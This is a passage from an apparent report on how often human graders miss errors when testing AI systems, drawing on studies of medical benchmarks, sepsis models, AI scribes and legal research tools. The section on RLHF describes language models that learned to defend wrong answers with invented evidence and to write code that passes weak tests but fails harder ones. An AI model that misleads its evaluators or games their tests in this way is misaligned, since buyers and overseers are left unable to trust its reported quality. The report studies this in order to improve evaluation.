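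The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about the safety of the recommended diet before they saw any answers, and another 2.0 afterwards. The lay users wrote none at either stage. In mathematics, the teachers wrote criteria about correct concepts and correct mathematical language, and again the lay users wrote none. Before seeing any answers, lay users did write slightly more criteria than dietitians about dietary information (5.4 on average, compared with 5.0). But they asked for things like a full list of ingredients, while one dietitian wanted breakfast cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar.

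Nobody in this study used the criteria to grade answers, so the study gives no miss rate. But it suggests a cause of false passes that more careful reading would not fix. A grader who has never thought about whether a diet could be harmful may pass a harmful one because the answer is clear and lists every ingredient. The experts' lists also had gaps. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after reading an answer that recommended them.

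People who build AI systems also describe errors differently from people who know the subject. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on a question-answering system's answers. The scientists and a developer who specialised in language processing then labelled the problems. They produced 49 labels, of which 20 were used by both sides, 15 only by the scientists, and 14 only by the developer.

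One question concerned the first trials of a set of microphones. The scientist recognised that the answer left out the main early trial, and labelled the problem as one of chronology. The developer wrote that the answer lacked detail and crucial information. Both labels are reasonable, but the scientist's would be more useful to someone correcting the answer. The developer labelled the scientists' written comments and did not have to find the problems unaided, so these figures do not count errors that the developer missed. With a single developer, it is also hard to know how much of the difference comes from expertise.

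In some subjects, lay graders consistently give higher ratings than experts. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Three experts and a varying number of crowd workers answered up to nine of 21 questions about each conversation. The crowd workers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

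The median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between crowd workers and experts, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. In one set of conversations, at least one crowd worker thought the reply validated the other person's feelings or showed understanding in 48% of the cases where experts considered it dismissive. One group of crowd workers received an hour of training but still did not reach the experts' level of agreement.

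These are measures of agreement, and the experts may not be the right standard here. The people who had asked for support also rated the replies on nine of the questions, and on six of those the crowd workers' ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd workers and the people seeking support were both just being polite. Even so, a person's own opinion should count for a lot in judging whether a reply made them feel understood. Similarly, a tenant can judge better than a lawyer whether the chatbot's reply was easy to follow, but the city can't use that judgment to check whether the deadline in the reply was right.

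### How many bad answers get through

*LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, by Li, Wu and colleagues, gives figures from which a miss rate can be calculated. The team used a collection of machine-written news-article summaries that crowd workers had rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Three people who had built summarisation systems and written about them had rated the same summaries, and the team treated these experts' ratings as the truth. It counted ratings of 4 or 5 as acceptable and lower ratings as unacceptable.

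| Quality | Share of summaries that were unacceptable | Acceptable summaries that crowd workers passed | Unacceptable summaries that crowd workers passed (miss rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 41% | 82% | 78% |
| Consistency with the article | 10% | 78% | 83% |
| Fluency | 7% | 77% | 70% |
| Relevance | 21% | 86% | 83% |

The miss rates are very high, but it is worse that the crowd workers passed bad summaries about as readily as good ones, as the last two columns show. When they marked a summary as inconsistent with its article, the system developers agreed only 8% of the time. About 10% of all the summaries were inconsistent, so picking some at random would have worked as well. As with the automatic check on the coffee chatbot, no formula can correct such scores. Combining several crowd workers' ratings did not help much.

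A lack of specialist knowledge cannot easily explain this, because the articles were ordinary news stories and a careful reader could check whether a summary contradicted them. Inattention and different ideas of what deserves a 3 or a 4 seem more likely causes. What counted as correct in this experiment was also a matter of judgment, so some misses may be honest disagreement. A city's housing officers would probably take the job more seriously than anonymous workers paid by the task, so 70% to 83% is a poor forecast of their results. But it is a reason to be wary of outsourcing an acceptance test to the cheapest graders.

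Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured miss rates against more reliable answer keys in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way of training language models. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second program to predict them, and then adjust the model to produce answers that the second program scores highly. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether RLHF improves a model's answers or only makes its mistakes harder to notice.

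For one task, 35 freelance readers judged answers to questions about long passages. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each question had two possible answers, and the model chose one and argued for it. The readers could see the passage and had three minutes to decide. The answer key came from groups of three to five people who had read the passages without a time limit. For the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34 on average.

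The readers accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers about the passages as correct before RLHF and 65.1% afterwards. When the training used a different source of human judgments, this rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Among the programmers, it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The team calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. The models barely became more accurate. Because the readers were choosing between two options, random guessing would have accepted half of the wrong answers, fewer than they accepted after training.

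The readers' comments suggest that this happened because the trained model defended wrong answers with selected or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. In a trial run, the programmers relied on simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. The trained model learned to write programs that passed such tests but failed harder ones, and its programs were also more difficult to read.

An increase of this size could decide a purchase. If the city's chatbot is right 85% of the time and the clerk passes 98% of its right answers and 41% of its wrong ones, it scores 89.5% on average, just under the city's threshold of 90%. If the clerk passes 65% of the wrong answers instead, the chatbot scores 93.1%, although its answers are no better. The vendor may have caused this unintentionally, just by training its chatbot on ratings from satisfied users.

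Wen and colleagues did not include experts with more time, so their experiment cannot show how much expertise would have helped. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than most people can read in the three minutes allowed, so a city that gave its staff half an hour per answer should expect fewer misses. The models were also small. The results are most useful as evidence that a grader's miss rate can change a lot when the vendor retrains its system, even if the grader and the questions stay the same.

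The passages contained the information needed to check an answer, but someone who asks a medical question usually has no such source. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions from an online health platform. Four physicians judged the accuracy of each answer by choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The team classified 56% of the answers as high-accuracy and 44% as low-accuracy. It then showed 300 lay people a mixture of these answers and ones that doctors had written on the platform.

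The participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and were inclined to follow the potentially harmful advice in them. In one of the three experiments, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were fairly confident whether or not they were right. They also found the low-accuracy answers easier to understand than the doctors' (an average of 4.56 out of 5, compared with 4.32).

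The participants rated the answers from 1 to 5 rather than passing or failing them, so these results cannot give a miss rate. "Low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians marked "maybe", so some may have been incomplete or debatable rather than plainly wrong. The doctors' answers were brief website replies, which may not have been clear. But if lay people trust a doubtful answer as much as a doctor's, a buyer should not expect its staff to identify doubtful answers by how trustworthy they seem.

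### When expertise seems to make little difference

Reiter (2023), in *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, recalls a 2009 evaluation of weather forecasts in which lay people and experts did give fairly similar results. Reiter thinks this may be typical of semi-technical subjects, and contrasts them with clinical notes, which a lay person could not evaluate at all. Most people have read many weather forecasts and know what they want from one, so they can tell whether a forecast is clear and useful. But they can do this without being able to check the forecast against the weather data, so the result may not extend to tests of correctness.

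A more recent experiment found no advantage for graders who claimed relevant expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to classify uses of the word "they" in Reddit comments. The word could refer to a group, an unspecified person (as in "any expert worth their salt"), or one specific individual. Hartmann's own labels were treated as correct, and they were very similar to those assigned independently by a colleague with expertise in linguistics. Crowd workers who had declared skills in "English language" were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not.

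A third group was made up of seven local students Hartmann recruited because they did well in linguistics classes. They averaged 80.8%, even though nearly all spoke English as a second language. With so few students, the difference from the crowd workers was not statistically significant. One of the students scored 95.7%, higher than anyone else in the experiment and every language model Hartmann tested.

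Hartmann's explanation is that the recruitment website had not made clear that "English language" meant linguistics, so the experts were not really experts. That seems plausible, and it makes the experiment weak evidence against expertise but better evidence against relying on people's own claims to have it. A city that asks for volunteers who "know housing" may get the same result. It could check by having the volunteers grade 20 answers that a lawyer has already graded. The participants classified pronouns rather than grading AI answers, so their accuracy does not translate into a miss rate.

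The experiment also shows when voting helps. Hartmann pooled the labels from the self-declared experts and the students and took the most common one for each comment. It was right 86.2% of the time, well above the average of either group. Voting on the summaries gave the opposite result because those crowd workers could hardly tell good summaries from bad ones.

### Errors that experts overlook

Experts can miss errors in a system's answers about their own work. In the second part of their study, Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited ten more scientists and engineers, with between 10 and 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers, wrote 12 questions about them, and spent up to two hours going through the system's answers. They first commented freely, then went through the answers again with a list of possible errors.

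Without the list, all ten scientists noticed that the system had misunderstood something in a paper, and eight noticed wrong details in answers that were broadly correct. A buyer would hire an expert to find these kinds of errors. But only one scientist noticed that the system had invented parts of citations, such as author names, journals or page numbers, and that scientist had seen a mistake in their own name. With the list, eight scientists reported such errors according to the paper's table, although its text names only five of those scientists.

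Some of the improvement may have come from reading the answers a second time. Nobody counted all the errors, so the experts' miss rate is unknown. Still, the people who knew the papers best missed made-up references to them, presumably because they were focused on the science, where their knowledge was useful, and not on page numbers.

Someone with no scientific training could have checked those page numbers. In the city's test, the housing lawyer should judge whether the chatbot states the law correctly, and a clerk could look up every section number and web link it cites. Having the lawyer do both would cost more and might catch fewer citation errors.

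Knowing who wrote an answer can also influence experts. The physicians in the study by Shekar and colleagues rated AI-written answers significantly higher when they did not know who had written them. Experts also often disagree with each other. In the translation experiment by Toral and colleagues, agreement between the two professionals was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This was about twice the agreement among the researchers. Experts would probably disagree less about a legal deadline, because ranking three translations requires finer judgment.

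### What happens as systems make fewer errors

The AI answers in most of these experiments came from much weaker systems than a buyer would be offered in late 2026. Better systems make fewer errors, which lowers the number of false passes even if graders are no better at catching errors. It is harder to tell whether graders become worse at finding the errors that remain.

Reiter describes an experiment in which therapists and lay people judged whether a reply in a counselling conversation was an appropriate reflection of what the client had said. The correlation between lay and expert ratings was 0.74 for replies written by GPT-2, but only 0.44 for those written by its more capable successor, GPT-3. Reiter suggests that GPT-3's faults were more subtle, or that its fluent writing misled the lay people.

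A less worrying explanation is that GPT-3 wrote fewer bad replies, so its replies varied less in quality. Correlations usually fall when there is less variation, so the drop from 0.74 to 0.44 could have happened even if lay people were just as good at spotting any particular fault. Miss rates would help to decide between the explanations, but Reiter gives only correlations.

The same experiment included replies by human therapists, which were identical in both rounds. Graders rated these replies as less coherent when they appeared alongside GPT-3's replies than alongside GPT-2's, and the effect was considerably stronger among lay people. The graders' standards seem to have shifted depending on the other replies they read. When a buyer compares vendors, a chatbot's score could likewise depend on which competitor the staff graded just before it. Mixing the vendors' answers in random order would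 at least have staff grade every chatbot alongside the same set of answers.

Errors might also be harder to find because they are rare. A clerk who has passed 200 good answers in a row may stop reading closely. The news summaries allow only a rough check of this idea. Of those summaries, 41% were unacceptable for coherence and 7% for fluency, yet the crowd workers missed 78% of the incoherent summaries and 70% of the ones that were not fluent. If rarity were the main problem, they should have done worse on fluency. However, bad grammar may be easier to notice than poor organisation. A proper test would keep the errors the same and vary only the number of good answers around them.

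Even if the rarity of errors doesn't affect a grader's attention, each miss matters more when the buyer is looking for a few serious errors. Suppose the city will reject any chatbot that gives a wrong deadline for contesting an eviction, and the one being tested gets this wrong once in every 100 such questions. The table shows how likely different graders are to find at least one error, and how many questions they would need for a 95% chance of doing so.

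| Grader | Chance of finding an error in 100 questions | Questions needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Misses nothing | 63% | 299 |
| Misses 10% of errors | 60% | 332 |
| Misses 50% of errors | 39% | 598 |

The clerk who misses half of the errors needs twice as many questions as a perfect grader, assuming every error is equally easy to find. If the clerk does not know the deadline, more questions won't help.

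Rare errors also make it harder to measure how many errors graders miss. If a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, ten of them wrong, and a city's staff catch five of the ten, the city would estimate that its staff miss 50% of errors, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 76%. Someone qualified would also have to check all 1,000 answers to establish that ten were wrong.

One way to estimate how many errors graders miss is to plant some. In their test of whole articles, Läubli and colleagues included a few translations with most of the words scrambled to catch graders who weren't reading properly, and they threw out one person's ratings because of it. The city could ask its lawyer to put one realistic mistake into each of 50 correct answers, such as 60 days in place of 30. The staff would then grade these among the chatbot's own answers, and the share of planted errors they passed would be an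 estimate of their miss rate.

The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors resemble the ones the chatbot makes. Scrambled words identify staff who are not paying attention, but a clerk who reads carefully and does not know the ordinance would notice them and still approve the wrong deadline. Realistic errors are hard to collect when the chatbot makes very few. Planting 50 errors also makes them more common than they will be in use, so if people read less closely when errors are rare, the staff will catch a larger share of errors in the test than in their daily work.

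## Medical AI evaluations checked a second time

Repeating a reported evaluation is another way, besides planting errors, to find out what graders miss. In medicine, physicians have rechecked the answer keys of widely used test sets, and researchers have tested vendors' products on patients at their own hospitals. The new results differed from the originals by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 30. But most of these re-audits changed the questions, the patients or the definition of an error, and very few had a more expert grader review the same answers.

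### Answer keys that physicians re-checked

A clerk who doesn't know the subject can grade a test accurately only if the answer key is correct. If the city's key listed 60 days as the deadline for landlords to return a deposit, when the correct answer is 30, the clerk would fail every chatbot that answered 30 and pass any that answered 60.

MedQA is a popular test set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Google recruited 18 US primary care physicians to review the full set, with at least three physicians per question. The physicians first answered each question themselves and noted whether it referred to something missing, such as a figure. Then they saw the official answer and could change their own. Google counted a fault only when all three members of a panel agreed. It found that 3.8%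 of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong official answer, and 0.7% had more than one right answer.

Google's medical model, Med-Gemini, scored 91.1% on the full test and 91.8% after Google removed the questions that all three physicians judged faulty. The score rose to 92.9% when two of the three physicians were enough to exclude a question, but Google then had to discard up to a fifth of the test. A buyer who required 92% would have rejected the model under the first rule and accepted it under the second.

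Google had an interest in finding fault with a test that its model had partly failed. However, the physicians checked every question, including those the model got right, so the exercise was less one-sided than an appeals process in which the vendor contests only its failures.

The physicians' choices overlapped by about 50% on average before they saw the official answers and by about 75% afterwards. Some presumably recognised a better answer, while others may have deferred to the official one. The figures overstate how much physicians disagree, because they could select several options and MedQA covers many specialties outside primary care. Still, a buyer who wants an expert to check an answer key should ask for the expert's own answers before showing the key.

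Experts can also disagree with an answer key because they trained elsewhere. In *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians trained in British practice answered 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong. When the clinicians disagreed with the key, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong, or British and American practice differed. The city would have the same problem if it hired a housing lawyer from another state.

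Some faults in medical test questions can be found without a physician. The medical students who screened questions for *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) threw out one whose answer key named the wrong nerve for chewing, an error anyone could have found by checking an anatomy textbook. The physician who reviewed samples for *Medmarks* (2026) found a question whose four options were only the letters A, B, C and D, and another that depended on a missing heart tracing. A buyer's own staff could remove questions like these before paying an expert to review the rest.

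### A key that a language model helped to write

MedCalc-Bench, which asks a model to calculate medical risk scores from a patient's notes, had far more serious problems. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to do the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) estimated that at least 27% of the 1,047 official answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script counted the same symptom score twice.

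The team had five copies of an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recalculate each answer in the old key without seeing the original. It generally kept a new answer if at least four copies agreed, which left 887 questions. Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed answers, one physician per question, without seeing either key. Their answers matched the old key 10 times and the new one 37 times. The 50 questions were among the worst cases, so the 80% mismatch with the old key overstates its overall error rate.

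The team graded four leading models on the 887 questions. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the old key and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the new one. The two keys disagreed on 286 of the questions, so a system that matched the new key perfectly would have scored about 68% on the old one. A hospital that required a score of 90% on the old key would have rejected that system.

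Part of the increase may not be real, though. An AI model wrote most of the new answer key too, and the models under test may make the same mistakes. Even in the cases that physicians reviewed, about a quarter of the new answers differed from the physicians' answers.

A faulty answer key can also lead a buyer to accept a bad system. Ye and colleagues trained one copy of a small model on the old answers and another on the new ones. On the 50 questions that physicians had answered, the copy trained on the old answers averaged 38.4% and the copy trained on the new ones averaged 51.9%. A vendor that trains on a public test may therefore build the key's mistakes into its product, and a buyer who grades with the same key will count those mistakes as correct.

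*MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) audited the same test set with help from AI models instead of physicians and found more than 20 errors in its calculators. One was a misspelling of "disease" that gave every patient with liver disease zero points for that condition. Finding such a typo requires reading the code but no medical training.

Krohn-Grimberghe also changed the test itself by giving the models the relevant formula. One model's score rose from 51.9% to 81.5%, a larger gain than Ye and colleagues got by correcting the answer key. Regardless of who grades the test, whether to supply formulas depends on whether the buyer wants a system that remembers them or one that can apply them. A hospital where doctors always use a calculator would probably want a system that can apply them.

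A stronger model then solved 140 of the 198 questions that the first model had still got wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe reviewed the remaining 58 and attributed 29 to a faulty answer key, another flaw in the test or an ambiguous question. This raised the stronger model's estimated achievable score from 94.7% to 97.4%. Unlike Google's re-check, this one covered only answers marked wrong, so it could only raise the score.

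### A physician re-grades a program's verdicts

*ClinicalBench* (2026) comes closer to isolating the grader's effect. A keyword-matching program graded answers to questions about patients' records, and a physician then regraded 240 of them. Their grades matched on 54.2%. The program was too strict on 40.4% and too lenient on 5.4%, so the overall score was 35 percentage points higher under the physician's grading.

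The program mostly erred on the side of rejection, which seems to suit a cautious buyer, but it did much worse on some kinds of question than on others. On questions about changes in a patient's treatment, the program gave one system 100%. The physician gave the same system 0% counting only fully correct answers, and 46.7% under a more lenient standard. The program had found the names of the right medicines but had not checked whether the comparison between them made sense. On questions about family history it made the opposite mistake, giving a system 0% where the physician gave it 90%, because sensible, cautious answers did not contain the expected words.

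These totals and the reported kappa of 0.18, which measures agreement beyond chance, imply that the program passed roughly 14% to 20% of the wrong answers and failed more than half of the right ones. Most of its errors came from defects in the reference answers rather than from the matching. A clerk who applied the same reference answers literally would probably have made many of the same errors.

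Physicians may also disagree with each other. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), two physicians independently marked errors in the reasoning behind 1,000 medical cases, and their chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was 0.69. That is good for a difficult task, but both physicians saw the same suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the record-keeping software that many US hospitals use. It also offers predictive models, including one that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported that the first version of this model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so guessing would score 0.5.

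Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospitals. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reporting an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for 18% of patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis.

Jercich reported at the time, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, explained why the study's results differed from Epic's in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, although hospitals bill differently, and had dated its onset from the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team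 used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use and disregarded warnings that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought its definition was not the one that matters to hospitals and patients.

Both sides used data in hospital records to determine which patients had sepsis, so a more expert grader did not cause the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63. The two sides differed in how they defined sepsis, when they thought it began, and which patients they studied.

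Later research shows more clearly how much the patients affect the results. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined outside tests of several Epic models and compared the results with Epic's own figures.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Combined AUC from outside tests |
|---|---|---|
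| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The figures for deterioration barely changed in outside tests, so vendors' claims sometimes hold up. The end-of-life model did much worse, but two of its three outside tests covered only cancer patients, for whom it scored 0.73 and 0.71. Among older adults in general, it scored 0.82. One of the sepsis studies covered nine hospitals in the same network, and the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Hospitals at opposite ends of that range could each run a careful test, with equally good graders, and reach different decisions about buying the same product.

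Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the results supported its claim. However, all four systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients, so the result may not apply to a hospital that skips this step.

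A model with a good AUC can still give staff many false alarms. When the alert level was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. The AUC also depended on how the researchers counted. At Michigan, it was 0.82 when they counted each visit once and 0.72 when they counted every prediction, which the model updated every 15 minutes.

The standard for a correct answer also remained imperfect. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis by automatic criteria rather than by having physicians read the records. Those criteria required an order for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counted as not having it. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the hospital, because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises that the model is unreliable at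 that stage, but those patients still need help.

Hospitals have plenty of physicians, but according to Wong and colleagues, they commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. A physician also could not have graded a warning just by reading it, because whether it was right depends on what happens to the patient over the next hours or days. To test the tool, a hospital has to choose a definition of sepsis, then record the predictions and compare them with the patients' later outcomes.

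### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. The software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is something the AI made up.

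In 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces after an investigation found that the company's stated hallucination rate was "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated the rate accurately. Healthcare Dive reported that the company paid no money in the settlement. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must clearly disclose what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them.

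The Attorney General's announcement did not give a different error rate, so the case does not show how far the claim was from the truth, or whether better graders would have found more hallucinations. Such a claim is also hard to test. Suppose the rate refers to summaries, and a hospital checks 1,000 of them perfectly. If the true rate were one in 100,000, the hospital would have a 99% chance of finding no errors. If the rate were ten times worse, the chance would still be 90%, so the hospital could not tell the two rates apart.

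The hospital would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of reading, or twice that if the readers overlook half of the severe hallucinations. A hospital is therefore unlikely to confirm or refute the figure on its own, but it can ask the vendor how many summaries people checked, who those people were, and what they counted as severe. If the vendor checked only 10,000, the claim is unsupported, however carefully it checked them.

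### Errors in AI-written clinical notes

An AI scribe listens to a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the note for the medical record. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before signing it, so doctors are the natural graders when a hospital tests a scribe.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a trial of an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. Thirty-one physicians who had volunteered to try it assessed 356 notes it had drafted for them. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, hallucinations in 11.5%, and things from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% of the notes contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft, for example, wrongly stated that the patient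 had diabetes.

These physicians were unusually well-qualified graders because they knew the medicine and the patient and had been in the room. But they worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, without comparing the notes with a recording. They also decided for themselves what counted as an omission, since the question on the form was whether the draft left out anything they would have put in. A physician who writes short notes would presumably report fewer omissions in the same draft than one who writes long notes.

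The vendor's records of how much the physicians edited their notes support this. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. A difference that large suggests the physicians had different standards or read with different amounts of care, though some may also have received worse drafts. Of the 960 notes with detailed records, the physicians left 14.9% unedited. Some of those drafts may have been perfect, but nobody can tell which ones without recordings.

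*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of another medical group's trial, also relied on clinicians auditing their own notes. It argues that independent validation is difficult because the underlying models are proprietary. That explains why outsiders can't predict a scribe's errors, but anyone with a recording can still compare it with the note.

Published error rates for AI scribes vary partly because people count different things. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks, mentions hallucination rates of around 1% to 3% and notes that some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. The clinicians in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* found 11 errors in AI-written summaries of simulated patient records and labelled only one of them a hallucination. A vendor could truthfully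 report either 11 errors or one hallucination from those results, and a buyer who saw only the lower number would get a much better impression of the product.

The unit of counting can make as much difference. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* compared the output of a scribe that also used video with a reference prepared by a person. The scribe got 46 of 2,160 pieces of information wrong, or about 2%. This rate is not directly comparable with those at Davis, where up to 18% of notes had a particular kind of error, because it counts pieces of information rather than notes. If a note contained 20 such pieces and the errors were independent, about a third of the notes would have at least one error.

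Overall quality scores can also hide errors. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each with one note by a clinician and one by AI for the same appointment. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 out of 40, against 34.6), mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs, the accuracy gap could easily be chance, but a buyer who looked only at the total would have missed it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* tested six products and rated the notes from three of them "excellent", although all six had left something out.

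Simulated visits avoid some of these difficulties because the researchers know what each person said. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes visits with an interpreter that contained 20 interpreting errors. One scribe reproduced 11 of them in its notes and the other reproduced 12. Two raters agreed on 39 of the 40 verdicts, a much higher rate than graders usually reach, presumably because they knew exactly which errors to look for. A doctor who had relied on the interpreter would probably have approved most of those notes, since they matched what the doctor had heard. A bilingual clerk with a recording might catch errors that the doctor could not.

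Taylor and colleagues suggest that future reviewers compare notes with transcripts. None of these studies had people grade the same notes from memory and against a recording, so they do not measure how many errors physicians miss when they grade from memory. If patients agreed to be recorded, a hospital could measure this during its own trial. Suppose physicians flagged errors in 18 of 100 notes, and a second clinician with the recordings confirmed all 18 and found errors in 12 more notes. The physicians would have missed errors in 12 of the 30 faulty notes, or 40%.

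## Legal AI evaluations checked a second time

A physician who checks an AI scribe's note without a recording has to rely on memory. Legal answers are easier to check in one respect, because they usually cite statutes and court decisions that anyone can look up. But an answer can cite a real case and still be wrong. A 2024 dispute over the two best-known legal research services in the United States centred on this difference between a real citation and a correct answer.

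### What the vendors promised

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated legal research. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they launched AI tools that answer legal questions using retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for relevant documents, then passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw. Neither company had published evidence for its claim.

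In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions before running the evaluation, so they could not select the ones that the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course. Another 70 concerned rules that differ between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. For example, one asked for a case showing that people who walk past solar panels and block the sun are stealing energy from the owner.

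### A standard with two parts

The graders first decided whether an answer was correct, and a single false statement made it incorrect. If it was correct, they checked whether the cited sources supported it. For example, an answer stating that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage passes if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established that right, but fails if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police questioning.

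Magesh and colleagues called an answer hallucinated if it was incorrect or if it cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. LexisNexis promised only that the links led to real legal documents. The team pointed out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet that standard.

Three graders with expertise in law marked the answers by hand. A fourth, working only from the written instructions, then marked a random sample of 48 without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.77. This is good agreement for a legal task, but it does not show whether the graders were too lenient or too strict in the other seven cases.

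The team later re-checked every answer it had marked as hallucinated, and the results barely changed. This second check could find answers wrongly marked as hallucinated, but not hallucinations the team had missed.

### What the graders found

The table gives the results for the three legal products and for GPT-4, a general-purpose model that had no legal database to search. The last column, calculated from the team's counts, shows the score each product would have received from a clerk who noticed incomplete answers but never false ones.

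| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Score from the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 82% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 75% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 92% |

The clerk would have chosen GPT-4, which gave the most false answers, because it nearly always gave an answer with a source. Real clerks would do better if they looked up the sources, because some of GPT-4's were invented. Still, a buyer who rewards complete, well-referenced answers without checking them may favour the product that guesses most often.

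Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more room for a false statement. Excluding incomplete answers, 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers and 44% of Westlaw's were hallucinated. If Lexis+ AI's errors had been spread evenly through the text, answers as long as Westlaw's would have raised its share to about 31%, so length probably explains only part of the difference.

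### The dispute over the wrong product

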